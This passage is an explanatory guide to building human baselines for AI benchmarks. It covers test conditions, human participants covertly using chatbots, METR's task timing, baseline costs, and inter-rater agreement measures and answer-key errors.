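Millière and Rathkopf recount that the people in that experiment had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In response, Andrew Lampinen gave language models a prompt with a few example sentences to make up for the difference. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that with only two examples, the smaller of Lampinen's models did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model outperformed people on almost all the structures. The two-example prompt still contained less information than the people's instructions. The models also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the earlier experiment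 with people.

Lampinen's result removes most of the support for the claim that people can handle this grammar and language models can't. It doesn't show how people would do without training. The cleanest design would test people and models in the same language, both with and without examples.

### When identical conditions are unfair

Lampinen made the conditions more alike, but making them identical can spoil a comparison. Firestone points out that psychologists who study reward give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults. Giving money to all three would treat them identically but reveal nothing about how rodents learn from rewards.

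The same test can also place an extra demand on either people or models. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Early studies found that language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles, but the models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

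The same time limit also affects people and models differently. Thirty minutes is a natural limit for a person, but a model is limited more by how much text it may generate while reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf note that a model can fail a problem when it is allowed little text and solve it when allowed more.

A team can adjust the test for the model or put people under the model's constraints. Firestone describes an experiment of the second kind. Image classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels had confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people also had to choose from such labels, they picked the classifier's answer more often than chance would predict. The answer format therefore accounted for part of what had looked like a difference in vision.

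Changing a test to help a model may end up doing the task for it. The ARC Prize Foundation saw this with harnesses, the software that developers build around a model to manage its memory, tools and strategy. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with a handcrafted harness partly reflect its designers' intelligence, and it leaves them off its official leaderboard. Liu and colleagues reported in October 2026 that models with well-designed harnesses had come close to the maximum score on the public games.

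A reasonable rule is to help with whatever is incidental to the ability being tested, but not with the ability itself. For example, a Python interpreter is fair in a test of analogies if counting is incidental to analogy, but it is unfair in a test of counting. People will disagree about some cases, including the scrambled alphabet. Reporting scores with and without help lets readers apply their own view of what the test is for.

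### Participants who secretly use AI

All this care is wasted if participants get their answers from a chatbot. Suppose people working alone would score $h$, the chatbot scores $m$, and a share $a$ of the answers comes from the chatbot. The measured "human" score is then

$$(1-a)\,h + a\,m$$

If people would score 60% on their own and a chatbot would score 90%, the human baseline rises to 60.3% when 1% of the answers come from the chatbot, to 63% when 10% do and to 84% when 80% do.

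Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues put it at 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a text-summarising task, which chatbots do well. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

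Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm which answers came from AI, and some workers may have ticked the box saying they had used AI without reading the question. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have worked together. These problems suggest that the platform is not a good place to collect a human baseline.

The best evidence so far comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, to 712,930 submissions they made to studies between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. About 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate could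 be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, or lower, because the sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

An AI-use rate of 1% would hardly change an average score. But benchmark items may attract more AI use than the typical study, since Sehgal and colleagues found that it was more common in longer and better-paid studies. AI use was also concentrated among a few workers, which matters for some kinds of baseline. One heavy user in a group of ten could set the best individual score, and a panel score could count an item as solvable when only the AI had solved it.

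The usual checks for AI use don't suit benchmarks well. Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended answers, but more than half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or exact answers, which many benchmarks use. Researchers rarely noticed or objected, and they paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions. These included all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

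Asking people not to use AI costs nothing and may help. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it and four of the 50 they didn't ask, though chance could explain a difference that small. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. At least 27.5% of participants there may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave one-word or irrelevant answers to open questions.

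Recording what participants do catches only some kinds of cheating. A keystroke log shows when someone pastes a paragraph, but not when they read "C" off a phone and press C. A screen recording, which METR uses for its baselines, should show a chatbot on the same computer, but not one on a phone. Asking people to think aloud, as Liu and colleagues did, makes copying harder to hide because participants have to give reasons for each step as they take it.

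Supervision by video lets someone watch the participant as well as the screen, although a phone may still be out of view. Testing in person solves most of these problems, because a supervisor can keep phones out of the room and stop anyone from taking the test twice. But it limits the sample to people who can travel to the test, as the ARC Prize Foundation's participants did in San Francisco. In-person testing is probably worth this restriction for a short multiple-choice test that models already do well on, because there is almost no way to tell that such an answer came from an AI.

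## Measuring time and cost per question

Supervision adds to the cost of a human baseline, but participants' time usually costs more. The time taken is also a useful result. If people and a model both score 70% on a benchmark, a company choosing between them will want to know that people took half an hour per item and the model two minutes. These times are hard to interpret unless the reader knows when the researchers started and stopped the clock, and how they treated attempts that ended without a correct answer.

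### When the clock runs

An attempt can include reading the instructions, reading the item, searching for information, working out the answer, typing it in and taking a break. A team has to decide which of these to time.

Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) used one of the simplest timing methods in *OfficeQA Pro*, a benchmark of questions about an 89,000-page archive of US Treasury Bulletins spanning nearly a century. Participants clicked "start" to reveal a question and start the clock, and "submit" to stop it. The researchers told them they were being timed and asked them to begin a question only when they were ready to finish it in one sitting, which should have kept most breaks out of the recorded times.

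Three annotators answered 30 questions drawn at random from a larger version of the benchmark that includes easier items. All three had helped write the benchmark, though none answered a question they had written or reviewed. They already knew the documents and the style of question, so equally skilled newcomers would probably have been slower.

When the annotators had to search the whole archive, they took 31.4 minutes per question on average and got 34.6% right. When the researchers gave them the pages they needed, they took 19.2 minutes and got 51.1% right. The difference of about 12 minutes is roughly how long the searching took. It may be too high, because the annotators did the archive round first and so had some practice by the second. The reverse order would have been worse, since they would already have known which pages to look for when they searched the archive.

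*QuALITY* (2021), a test of reading long articles, let participants spend as long as they liked on the question and its answer options. They then clicked a button that revealed the article and started a 45-second countdown. The countdown tested whether people could find the answer by skimming, and timing the question as well would have partly tested how fast they read questions. Participants got 48.2% of the main questions right, and the benchmark's hard subset excludes any question that most people could answer this way.

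Overhead matters most for short items. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts at METR's tasks and found that on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Two ten-minute tasks could therefore involve 2.5 minutes of real work in one case and 7.5 minutes in the other.

METR's usual timing set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to the measured time. This matters little for an hour-long task but makes the measurement useless for a two-second one, so METR built a separate web application for its shortest tasks. The application starts timing after the general instructions and stops when the person chooses an answer.

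### How METR measures the length of a task

METR needs human times because it describes a model's ability as a "time horizon". It expects a model with a two-hour time horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. An error in the human times therefore causes an error in the model's estimated time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR employees made 249 attempts on the shortest tasks, which take seconds. Outside contractors made the other 558 on two sets of longer tasks, spending an average of about four and a half hours on each attempt. One set, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from a minute to about 30 hours. The other, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended problems in AI research.

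On HCAST, the contractors worked in the same software environment as the models. METR paid them a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other contractors. It recorded their screens and audio and reviewed the recordings by hand to prevent cheating. It removed failed attempts and attempts with other problems, such as use of banned AI tools. It took the geometric mean of the remaining times as each task's length. For 21 of the 97 tasks, it had no suitable successful attempt, so its researchers estimated the length, partly from similar tasks and from trial runs under looser conditions.

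RE-Bench fixed the time and measured the score instead. Contractors had eight hours and were told to do as well as they could. METR counted each task as eight hours long and set the pass mark for models at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. This method works well when a better answer is always possible, because even a poor attempt produces a usable score, but it doesn't suit questions with one right answer. The contractors could use AI tools, so the pass marks may be higher than people would have reached without them.

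It is unclear how many of the longer attempts failed. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes in 558 attempts (51%) on HCAST and RE-Bench together, but also 286 successes in "approximately 460" attempts (62%) on HCAST alone. Both figures appear in the first and latest versions of the paper. The gap of about 100 may be the RE-Bench attempts, which nobody could pass or fail in the ordinary sense, but Kwa and colleagues don't explain it. On either count, a large share of the attempts at METR's longer tasks did not affect the task lengths.

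### Different lengths from the same attempts

Suppose five people attempt one invented task, with a limit of eight hours.

| Person | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 hour | Solved it |
| Ben | 2 hours | Solved it |
| Chloe | 3 hours | Gave up |
| Dev | 4 hours | Solved it |
| Elif | 8 hours | Ran out of time |

The arithmetic mean of the three successful times is (1 + 2 + 4) / 3, or 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. Both means exclude Elif's time because the attempt was unsuccessful, so neither would change if Elif had worked for 80 hours.

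Survival analysis can include Chloe and Elif. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, so the researchers know only the minimum time those patients survived. Similarly, we know only that Chloe needed more than three hours and Elif more than eight.

The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, tracks the share of people who have not yet solved the task. The share falls from 100% to 80% when Ana succeeds, and to 60% when Ben does. Chloe then leaves without solving the task, so the share stays at 60%, but only two people are still working. When one of them, Dev, succeeds at four hours, the share halves to 30%. This is the first time it drops below 50%, so the estimated median time is four hours, twice the geometric mean.

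METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest and pull the arithmetic mean upwards, while the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better. In its January 2026 post, METR estimated that switching to the arithmetic mean would make its averages about 25% longer.

That estimate agrees with a later measurement of how much people's times vary. In March 2026, METR calculated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so a one-hour task will usually produce times between 20 minutes and three hours. In statistical terms, the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation σ of 0.78. When times follow this pattern and n people succeed, the expected arithmetic mean exceeds the expected geometric mean by a factor of

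$$\exp\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\right)$$

METR has roughly four successful attempts for each HCAST task that people completed. With n = 4, the factor is 1.26.

A team can use the same σ to estimate how many people it needs. The geometric mean of three successful attempts has an 80% chance of falling within a factor of 1.8 of the true length. To get within 25% with the same confidence, a team would need about 20 successes per task. Few teams can afford that, so the published time for a single task is usually rough, even when the average over a whole benchmark is fairly reliable.

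### Whether failures should count

METR left failures out partly because it would have needed many more attempts at each task to work out how the chance of success rises with time spent. It also believed that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

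METR's pay scheme made this worse. A stuck contractor could expect to earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task. Using the method they apply to models, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the contractors, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider this time horizon artificially low because so many failures seemed to result from the incentives.

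*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects to the exclusion of failures. People could drop tasks that were going badly, and most had to stop at about eight hours, so the successful times come disproportionately from people who found the task quick. It gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes them from 1 to 100 hours, with every time in the range equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful attempts at both tasks will average 4.5 hours, although the true averages are 5.5 hours and more than 50 hours.

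However, the success rates would show the difference, because about 78% of people would finish the first task in time and only 7% would finish the second. Four and a half hours is a reasonable length for the first task but close to meaningless for the second, which hardly anyone would finish. A time based on successful attempts should therefore always appear with the share of attempts that succeeded.

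METR accepts that counting only successes creates a bias. Kwa and colleagues write that it makes tasks look shorter and models less capable than they are, especially on the longer tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time. METR adds in its January post that survival analysis would have produced longer times.

Survival analysis assumes that people who stop would otherwise have finished at about the same rate as those who carry on, so it would not have settled the matter. The assumption is reasonable if Chloe stopped because she had a train to catch. If she stopped because she had no idea how to proceed, the estimate of four hours is too low. If she stopped because another task paid better, her three hours reflect the pay scheme more than the task.

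Other errors make METR's times too long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that the contractors' lack of context is one of them. METR's March analysis adds that the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since some tasks rank at the top only because the people who tried them happened to be slow. Nobody knows whether these errors outweigh the effect of dropping failures.

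The dispute matters more for estimating how long a particular task takes, or what one model's horizon is, than for METR's main finding, which is how quickly time horizons are growing. If every task is really twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The contributor, who could have earned more by reporting a longer time, also distrusted METR's estimates for tasks that nobody had completed. But removing those tasks from METR's public data hardly changed the forecast.

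Other teams can avoid much of this argument by publishing how long each attempt took, its outcome and the participant's reason for stopping. They can also pay participants for their time whether or not they succeed, and set a minimum time before anyone may give up.

### Searches that people abandon

Giving up is a particular problem with search tasks, because a person who has found nothing after an hour can't tell how much longer the search will take. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) tested people on such tasks in *HyperBrowseComp*. Their benchmark, which follows the earlier BrowseComp, has 423 questions in 13 languages, with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. The search for one answer starts with a remark in a video about a driving game and ends at a Swiss bank's pay report.

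Native speakers attempted 30 questions, ten each in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. They could browse the web but not use language models, and could give up after an hour. They answered 15 questions correctly and 11 incorrectly, and gave up on four.

Aji and colleagues kept all 30 attempts in their timing, including the four that people abandoned. The mean time was 89.5 minutes and the median was 54.6. The difference comes mostly from the Thai questions, which had a median of 60 minutes and a mean of 160, so the slower five of the ten Thai attempts must have averaged more than four hours.

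The median better describes a typical attempt, but a budget has to be based on the mean. At the median time, these 30 attempts would have taken 27 hours, but they took almost 45. They produced 15 correct answers, so each correct answer required about three hours of human work, more than three times the median time per attempt.

The rule that people could give up only after an hour also affected the results. People who would have abandoned a question after ten minutes had to continue for another 50, which probably raised both the success rate and the median time. Search times from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if their rules for giving up are similar.

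### Cost per attempt and per correct answer

The average cost of an attempt is

$$c_{\text{attempt}} = w\,\bar{t} + b + \frac{F}{N}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly pay, $\bar{t}$ is the arithmetic mean time in hours over all attempts, including failures, and $b$ is the average bonus. $F$ covers the costs that don't depend directly on how long each attempt takes, such as recruitment, training and checking, and $N$ is the number of attempts. If a share $p$ of attempts succeed, the cost of a correct answer is

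$$c_{\text{correct}} = \frac{c_{\text{attempt}}}{p}$$

The second formula divides the total time spent on all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of successful attempts. In the example with Ana and the others, five people worked for 18 hours in total and produced three solutions, so each solution took an average of six hours of paid work, although the geometric mean was two hours.

Suppose a team wants three people to answer each of 200 items, which makes 600 attempts. It recruits 30 people, who answer 20 items each, and pays them $40 an hour. It expects an average of 20 minutes per attempt and a success rate of 60%. All the rates in this budget are invented.

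| Expense | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the items | 600 attempts × 20 minutes × $40 an hour | $8,000 |
| Instructions and practice | 30 people × 1 hour × $40 | $1,200 |
| Bonuses | 360 correct answers × $2 | $720 |
| Replacing spoiled attempts | 30 attempts × 20 minutes × $40 an hour | $400 |
| Recruitment platform's fee | 25% of the payments above | $2,580 |
| Reviewing a tenth of the recordings | 60 recordings × 20 minutes × $40 an hour | $800 |
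| **Total** | | **$13,700** |

The baseline costs about $23 per attempt and $38 per correct answer. A team that budgeted only for the time spent answering would have expected $13 and $22.

The total depends most on pay and on slow attempts. At the $95 an hour that GPQA reportedly paid its specialists, answering the items would cost $19,000 instead of $8,000. If one attempt in ten took three hours and the rest still took 20 minutes, the median wouldn't change, but the mean would rise to 36 minutes and the cost of answering to $14,400. A small pilot can easily miss such slow attempts, so a time limit or a generous budget reserve is sensible.

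Three people per item may also be too few to time the hard items. If each person has a 60% chance of solving any given item, all three will fail on about 13 of the 200. On items that each person has only a 20% chance of solving, all three will fail about half the time. The team then has no successful attempt to time and, like METR, has to estimate the time or pay for more attempts.

Long tasks cost far more. One of the METR paper's authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people, not counting the software or the payments for writing tasks. If that money paid for the 558 longer attempts, it came to at least $270 per attempt and at least $520 for each of the 286 successes. These figures are rough because the spending may not cover exactly the attempts counted in the paper.

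### Comparing the cost with a model's

The formulas also work for models, with the developer's charges for running the model in place of wages. In the tests by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini cost $2.80 per question and was right 30.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-5.1 cost $4.06 and was right 45.1% of the time. Both models cost about $9 per correct answer, so GPT-5 Mini saved nothing for a user who needed correct answers.

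A model's time and cost depend heavily on the set-up. On the 30 questions that the annotators also answered, models averaged 15.4 minutes when they searched the original PDF files and 3.5 minutes when they searched text already extracted from them. Aji and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash took about 18 minutes per question with Google's own search and three minutes with another company's, but its accuracy fell from 31.7% to 22.2% with the faster tool. A claim that a model is ten times as fast as people should therefore specify the tools and the form of the documents. METR doesn't publish exact running times for models, partly because they vary so much between hosting companies.

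In October 2026, Mercor, a company that hires people to train and test AI models, published a cost comparison by one of its researchers, Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*. Barton concludes from the results that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it is well placed to sell that service. It told Fortune (2026) that it had taken on 30,000 contractors in the previous year.

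Twelve licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, attempted four tasks involving a company's month-end accounts. They had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

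Barton compares the cost per marking-scheme criterion met, a version of cost per correct answer that gives credit for partly correct work. This cost was $10.35 for the accountants and $0.21 for Claude, a ratio of 49. The human figure uses the median wage of US accountants, so it leaves out the recruitment and checking costs of running a real baseline.

The accountants' low scores explain only part of that ratio. If they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost would have fallen to about $3.80 per criterion, still 18 times Claude's. So even if the marking was too harsh, Claude was much cheaper on these tasks.

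The marking seems to have been harsh. The tasks were simplified versions of tasks Mercor had designed to make AI models fail, and they contained hidden requirements that built on one another, so overlooking one number could ruin a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton calls the participants junior, but five and a half years' experience arguably makes some of them mid-level, in which case they did worse than the writers expected.

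Participants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company, so they were more like METR's contractors than its maintainers. The benchmark behind the tasks covers only bookkeeping and closing the accounts each month. Mercor (2026) says it doesn't test tax, auditing or how a model responds when it needs clarification. The study is good evidence that a model can do this kind of well-defined work more cheaply than an accountant who is new to the company, but Barton doesn't claim it shows that accountants are replaceable.

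A firm that used the model would also have to pay someone to check its answers, at least until the firm trusted them. Suppose a model costs $2 per attempt and is right 90% of the time, and a person paid $40 an hour spends five minutes checking each answer. Checking raises the cost per correct answer from $2.22 to $5.93, most of which is the checker's pay. The model is still much cheaper than the people in the budget above, who cost $22 per correct answer, but the difference shrinks from a factor of ten to less than four.

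## Checking whether people agree

A team that pays several people to answer each item can check how often they agree. On the invented five-item test, Ruth, Tomas and Ines form three pairs, which gives 15 comparisons. Five of these match, so the agreement between participants is 33%. Their agreement with the reference answers is the success rate, 53%. If the team had also hired two raters to mark the answers, it could report how often the two gave the same mark.

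Agreement between participants shows whether people working separately reach the same answer, and a team can calculate it before an answer key exists. Agreement with the reference answers depends on both the participants and the key, so a low figure could mean that either is wrong. Agreement between raters shows how much a score depends on who marked the answer, though two raters may give the same mark for different reasons.

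People can agree and still be wrong, as Tomas and Ines were when they both said that the pen costs 10 cents. But if an item has only one right answer, disagreement between two people shows that at least one of them is wrong. Two people who agree on a share $p$ of such items can therefore have an average success rate of at most $(1+p)/2$. Ruth and Ines agreed on one item in five, so their average couldn't exceed 60%, which is what they scored.

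### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way. With three or more people, a team can average over all the pairs or count only the items everyone agreed on, which gives a lower figure. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that percent agreement can overstate reliability because people sometimes agree by chance, especially when one label is much more common than the others.

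Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement between two people, and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each person assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two raters each label every item in two sets of 100 as "sound" or "flawed". In each set they disagree on ten items, five in each direction.

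| | Balanced set | Unbalanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "sound" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "flawed" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the balanced set, each rater calls half the items sound, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80. In the unbalanced set, each rater calls 90 items sound and 10 flawed. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

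Kappa is lower for the unbalanced set because the raters would have agreed on 82 items even if they had labelled at random. Each rater flagged ten items as flawed, but they agreed on only five of them. Anyone who relied on one rater to find the flawed items would get a list with five items that the other rater rejects, which is hard to guess from "90% agreement".

Kappa is also less precise when one label is rare. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 0.9 for the balanced set and from about 0.1 to 0.8 for the unbalanced one. James recommends always reporting the interval.

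*Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, contains a more extreme case. Three annotators sorted questions into two categories. All three agreed on 84% of the questions, and the average pair agreed on 89%. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more people, was only 0.25, and its confidence interval included zero. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88.

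AC1 would also be 0.88 for the unbalanced set in the table, where kappa is 0.44. When one label dominates, AC1 stays close to the raw agreement, so it can be high even if the raters can't agree on which items deserve the rare label. Kappa gives a more useful warning to a team looking for those items. Publishing the counts, as in the table's first three rows, lets readers calculate either statistic.

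High raw agreement can be worthless. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) compared human and automatic grading of Persian idioms that language models had produced. The human raters judged 94% of one model's translations to be literal or made up. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a grader, agreed with the raters on 73% of them, with a kappa of 0.15. A grader that gave every translation the same bad label without reading it would have agreed on 94%, with a kappa of zero.

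Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of people and with missing labels, so it suits a baseline in which each person answers only some of the items. On a graded scale, it can give small differences between labels less weight than large ones. For two people who label everything, alpha and kappa differ slightly because alpha pools both people's labels to estimate chance, although James calls the two equivalent. For the unbalanced set, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444.

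### How the grading scale changes agreement

Raters agree less often when they have more grades to choose from. In *EpiQAL*, Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) used language models to write and check benchmark questions about research papers on infectious diseases. Three doctoral students in computer science with biomedical training rated 120 of the questions, 40 from each of the benchmark's three parts. They scored qualities such as clarity and the correctness of the answer as 1 (poor), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (good).

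| | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same score | 68.8% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Same verdict on "acceptable or not" | 95.0% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| Scores of both 1 and 3 | 3.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

The same ratings therefore give agreement of either 47.5% or 91.5% for Part B. Wei and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement was between "acceptable" and "good". The low rate of opposite scores supports this, as does a check by an epidemiology faculty member who rated 30 of the questions without seeing the students' scores. The faculty member agreed with the students' majority on "acceptable or not" at least 96% of the time in each part.

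However, agreement above 91% can arise by chance when raters seldom use "poor", and these raters probably did so seldom, because the average scores were high. If each of three raters called a random 3% of items poor, all three would give the same verdict on 91% of all items. As in the unbalanced set, the useful figure is how often the raters picked the same items as poor.

The rating scale should match the decision it informs. A team deciding which items to drop needs only "acceptable or not", while a team ranking items by quality needs finer grades and has to accept lower agreement. Either team should choose its scale before seeing the ratings, because merging grades afterwards nearly always makes agreement look better.

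A pilot can show which distinctions people are able to make. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) had people judge whether a reply was a reasonable way to continue a conversation. In pilot studies, people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so in the final version they answered only yes or no.

### Experts and non-experts in ARFBench

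If expertise gives people a shared way of reading a problem, experts should agree with one another more than with non-experts. Data from *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) allow a small test of this. The benchmark has 750 multiple-choice questions about graphs from real software failures at Datadog, which sells monitoring tools. Four Datadog researchers who work on this type of data, two of whom were experts in software monitoring, answered 188 of the questions. All four first had to score at least 90% on 16 practice questions.

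The experts got 72.7% of the questions right and the non-experts 69.7%. Kappa was 0.667 between the two experts and 0.627 between the two non-experts. For the four pairs of one expert and one non-expert, it ranged from 0.666 to 0.711, so the experts agreed with the non-experts about as much as with each other, or slightly more.

All these differences could be due to chance, since each kappa has a margin of error of at least about 0.07 with 188 questions. The results suggest that expertise in software monitoring added little on these questions, and that a team could recruit from the wider group without changing the baseline much. They don't show how a novice would do, because the "non-experts" were also skilled at reading such graphs.

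Xie and colleagues describe these kappas as "substantial", the usual word for values between 0.6 and 0.8. James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds. The word could easily mislead readers here, because two experts in substantial agreement still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

### Finding out why people disagree

Low agreement can have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

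| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Careless participants | Someone disagrees with everyone else, or with their own earlier answers | Apply an exclusion rule written before the test |
| An ambiguous item | Careful people split between two readings of the question | Reword the item and test it on new people, or drop it |
| Several valid answers | Each of the competing answers survives a check | Accept all of them |
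| A wrong reference answer | Careful people agree with each other but not with the key | Check the source, correct the key and rescore everyone |

A team can check for carelessness by giving people some items twice. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which compared people's labels for the mood of tweets in 13 languages, found that people nearly always agreed with themselves more than with others. The study attributed the one exception, a set of emoji labels, to many poor-quality labels from Spanish annotators. When people contradict themselves on an item, a stable difference of opinion can't be the cause, but they may not have been careless either, since anyone can waver on a hard item. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that people contradicted themselves in all four language tasks it tested, and reports that researchers rarely measure this.

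Including a few items with obvious answers can help show whether low agreement comes from careless raters or hard items. Subasic and colleagues had five people judge each reply. The raters' average kappa was only 0.33, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. Some of the replies were chosen at random, and others reworded what the original writer had said. The raters gave the random replies the lowest marks and the reworded ones the highest, and they agreed most on these two kinds. They were evidently paying attention, so the low kappa probably reflects how hard the other replies were to judge.

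Asking participants to explain their answers is the easiest way to find ambiguity. If item 5 on the invented test had left out "averaged over time", people's explanations would have revealed the omission. A team that drops an ambiguous item has to drop it for models too, and should publish the scores with and without it.

An item may also be clear and have more than one good answer. Wei and colleagues give the example of a study that identifies several species that spread a disease. If a question asks what spreads it, each of those species is a correct answer. On matters of judgement, such as whether a remark is offensive, there may be no single truth. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, criticises the usual practice of treating variation in people's answers as noise. For items like these, a team can report the share of people who gave each answer and compare the model's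 answers with that distribution.

When careful people agree with each other but not with the answer key, the key may be wrong. Agreement among models against the key can also help to find such errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used models' answers to pick out suspicious items, which people then checked. On one GSM8K word problem, 107 of 134 models gave an answer that didn't match the key, and the reviewers judged that those models had read the question in the more natural way.

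Still, when most people disagree with the key, that is only a reason to check it. Most people also get the pen question wrong on the invented test, even though the key is right. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, handles disputed answers well. In roughly 95 cases, a capable system disagreed with the key but the reviewers couldn't prove the key wrong, so they left the answer unchanged and documented the dispute.

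Some apparent errors come from the marking. An automatic marker can reject a correct answer because its format differs from the key's, even though the key is right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts this as a separate kind of fault. Similarly, two people's transcripts of the same recording can differ only in spelling.

### Settling disputes

Adjudication means having someone settle the items people disagreed on. Hosseini and colleagues used a common arrangement: two native Persian speakers labelled every output, and a third helped resolve their disagreements. The adjudicator should see the item, the competing answers and the reasons for each, but not who gave them or which one a model chose. Otherwise the adjudicator may favour a senior colleague's answer because of who gave it.

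A team should calculate agreement from the labels people gave before any discussion. Two people who talk until they agree will reach 100%, however often they disagreed at first. *Gold vs. Translation* reports agreement on the original labels, before a review that used a language model. Publishing the original labels lets others see which items people disagreed on.

In a human baseline, the adjudicator should decide the reference answers but never change the participants' answers. If a participant answers that "refrigerator" has three r's and accepts after a discussion that it has four, her recorded answer is still 3, because changing it would give her a second attempt that the model didn't get. If the adjudicator corrects a reference answer, the team has to rescore every person and every model against it.

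### Errors in published answer keys

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often questions in MMLU, the best-known multiple-choice benchmark, contain errors. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of its 57 subjects. They decided whether each question and its options were clear, whether it had exactly one right answer, and whether that answer matched the key. Where possible, they also looked up the question's original source.

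Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 9% of the MMLU questions they sampled. Adjusting for subject size, they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the sampled questions had a fault and about a third had a wrong answer key. Logical fallacies and college chemistry came next, with faults in more than 20% each. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* gives several subjects an error rate above 50%, but Gema and colleagues found a rate that high only in virology.

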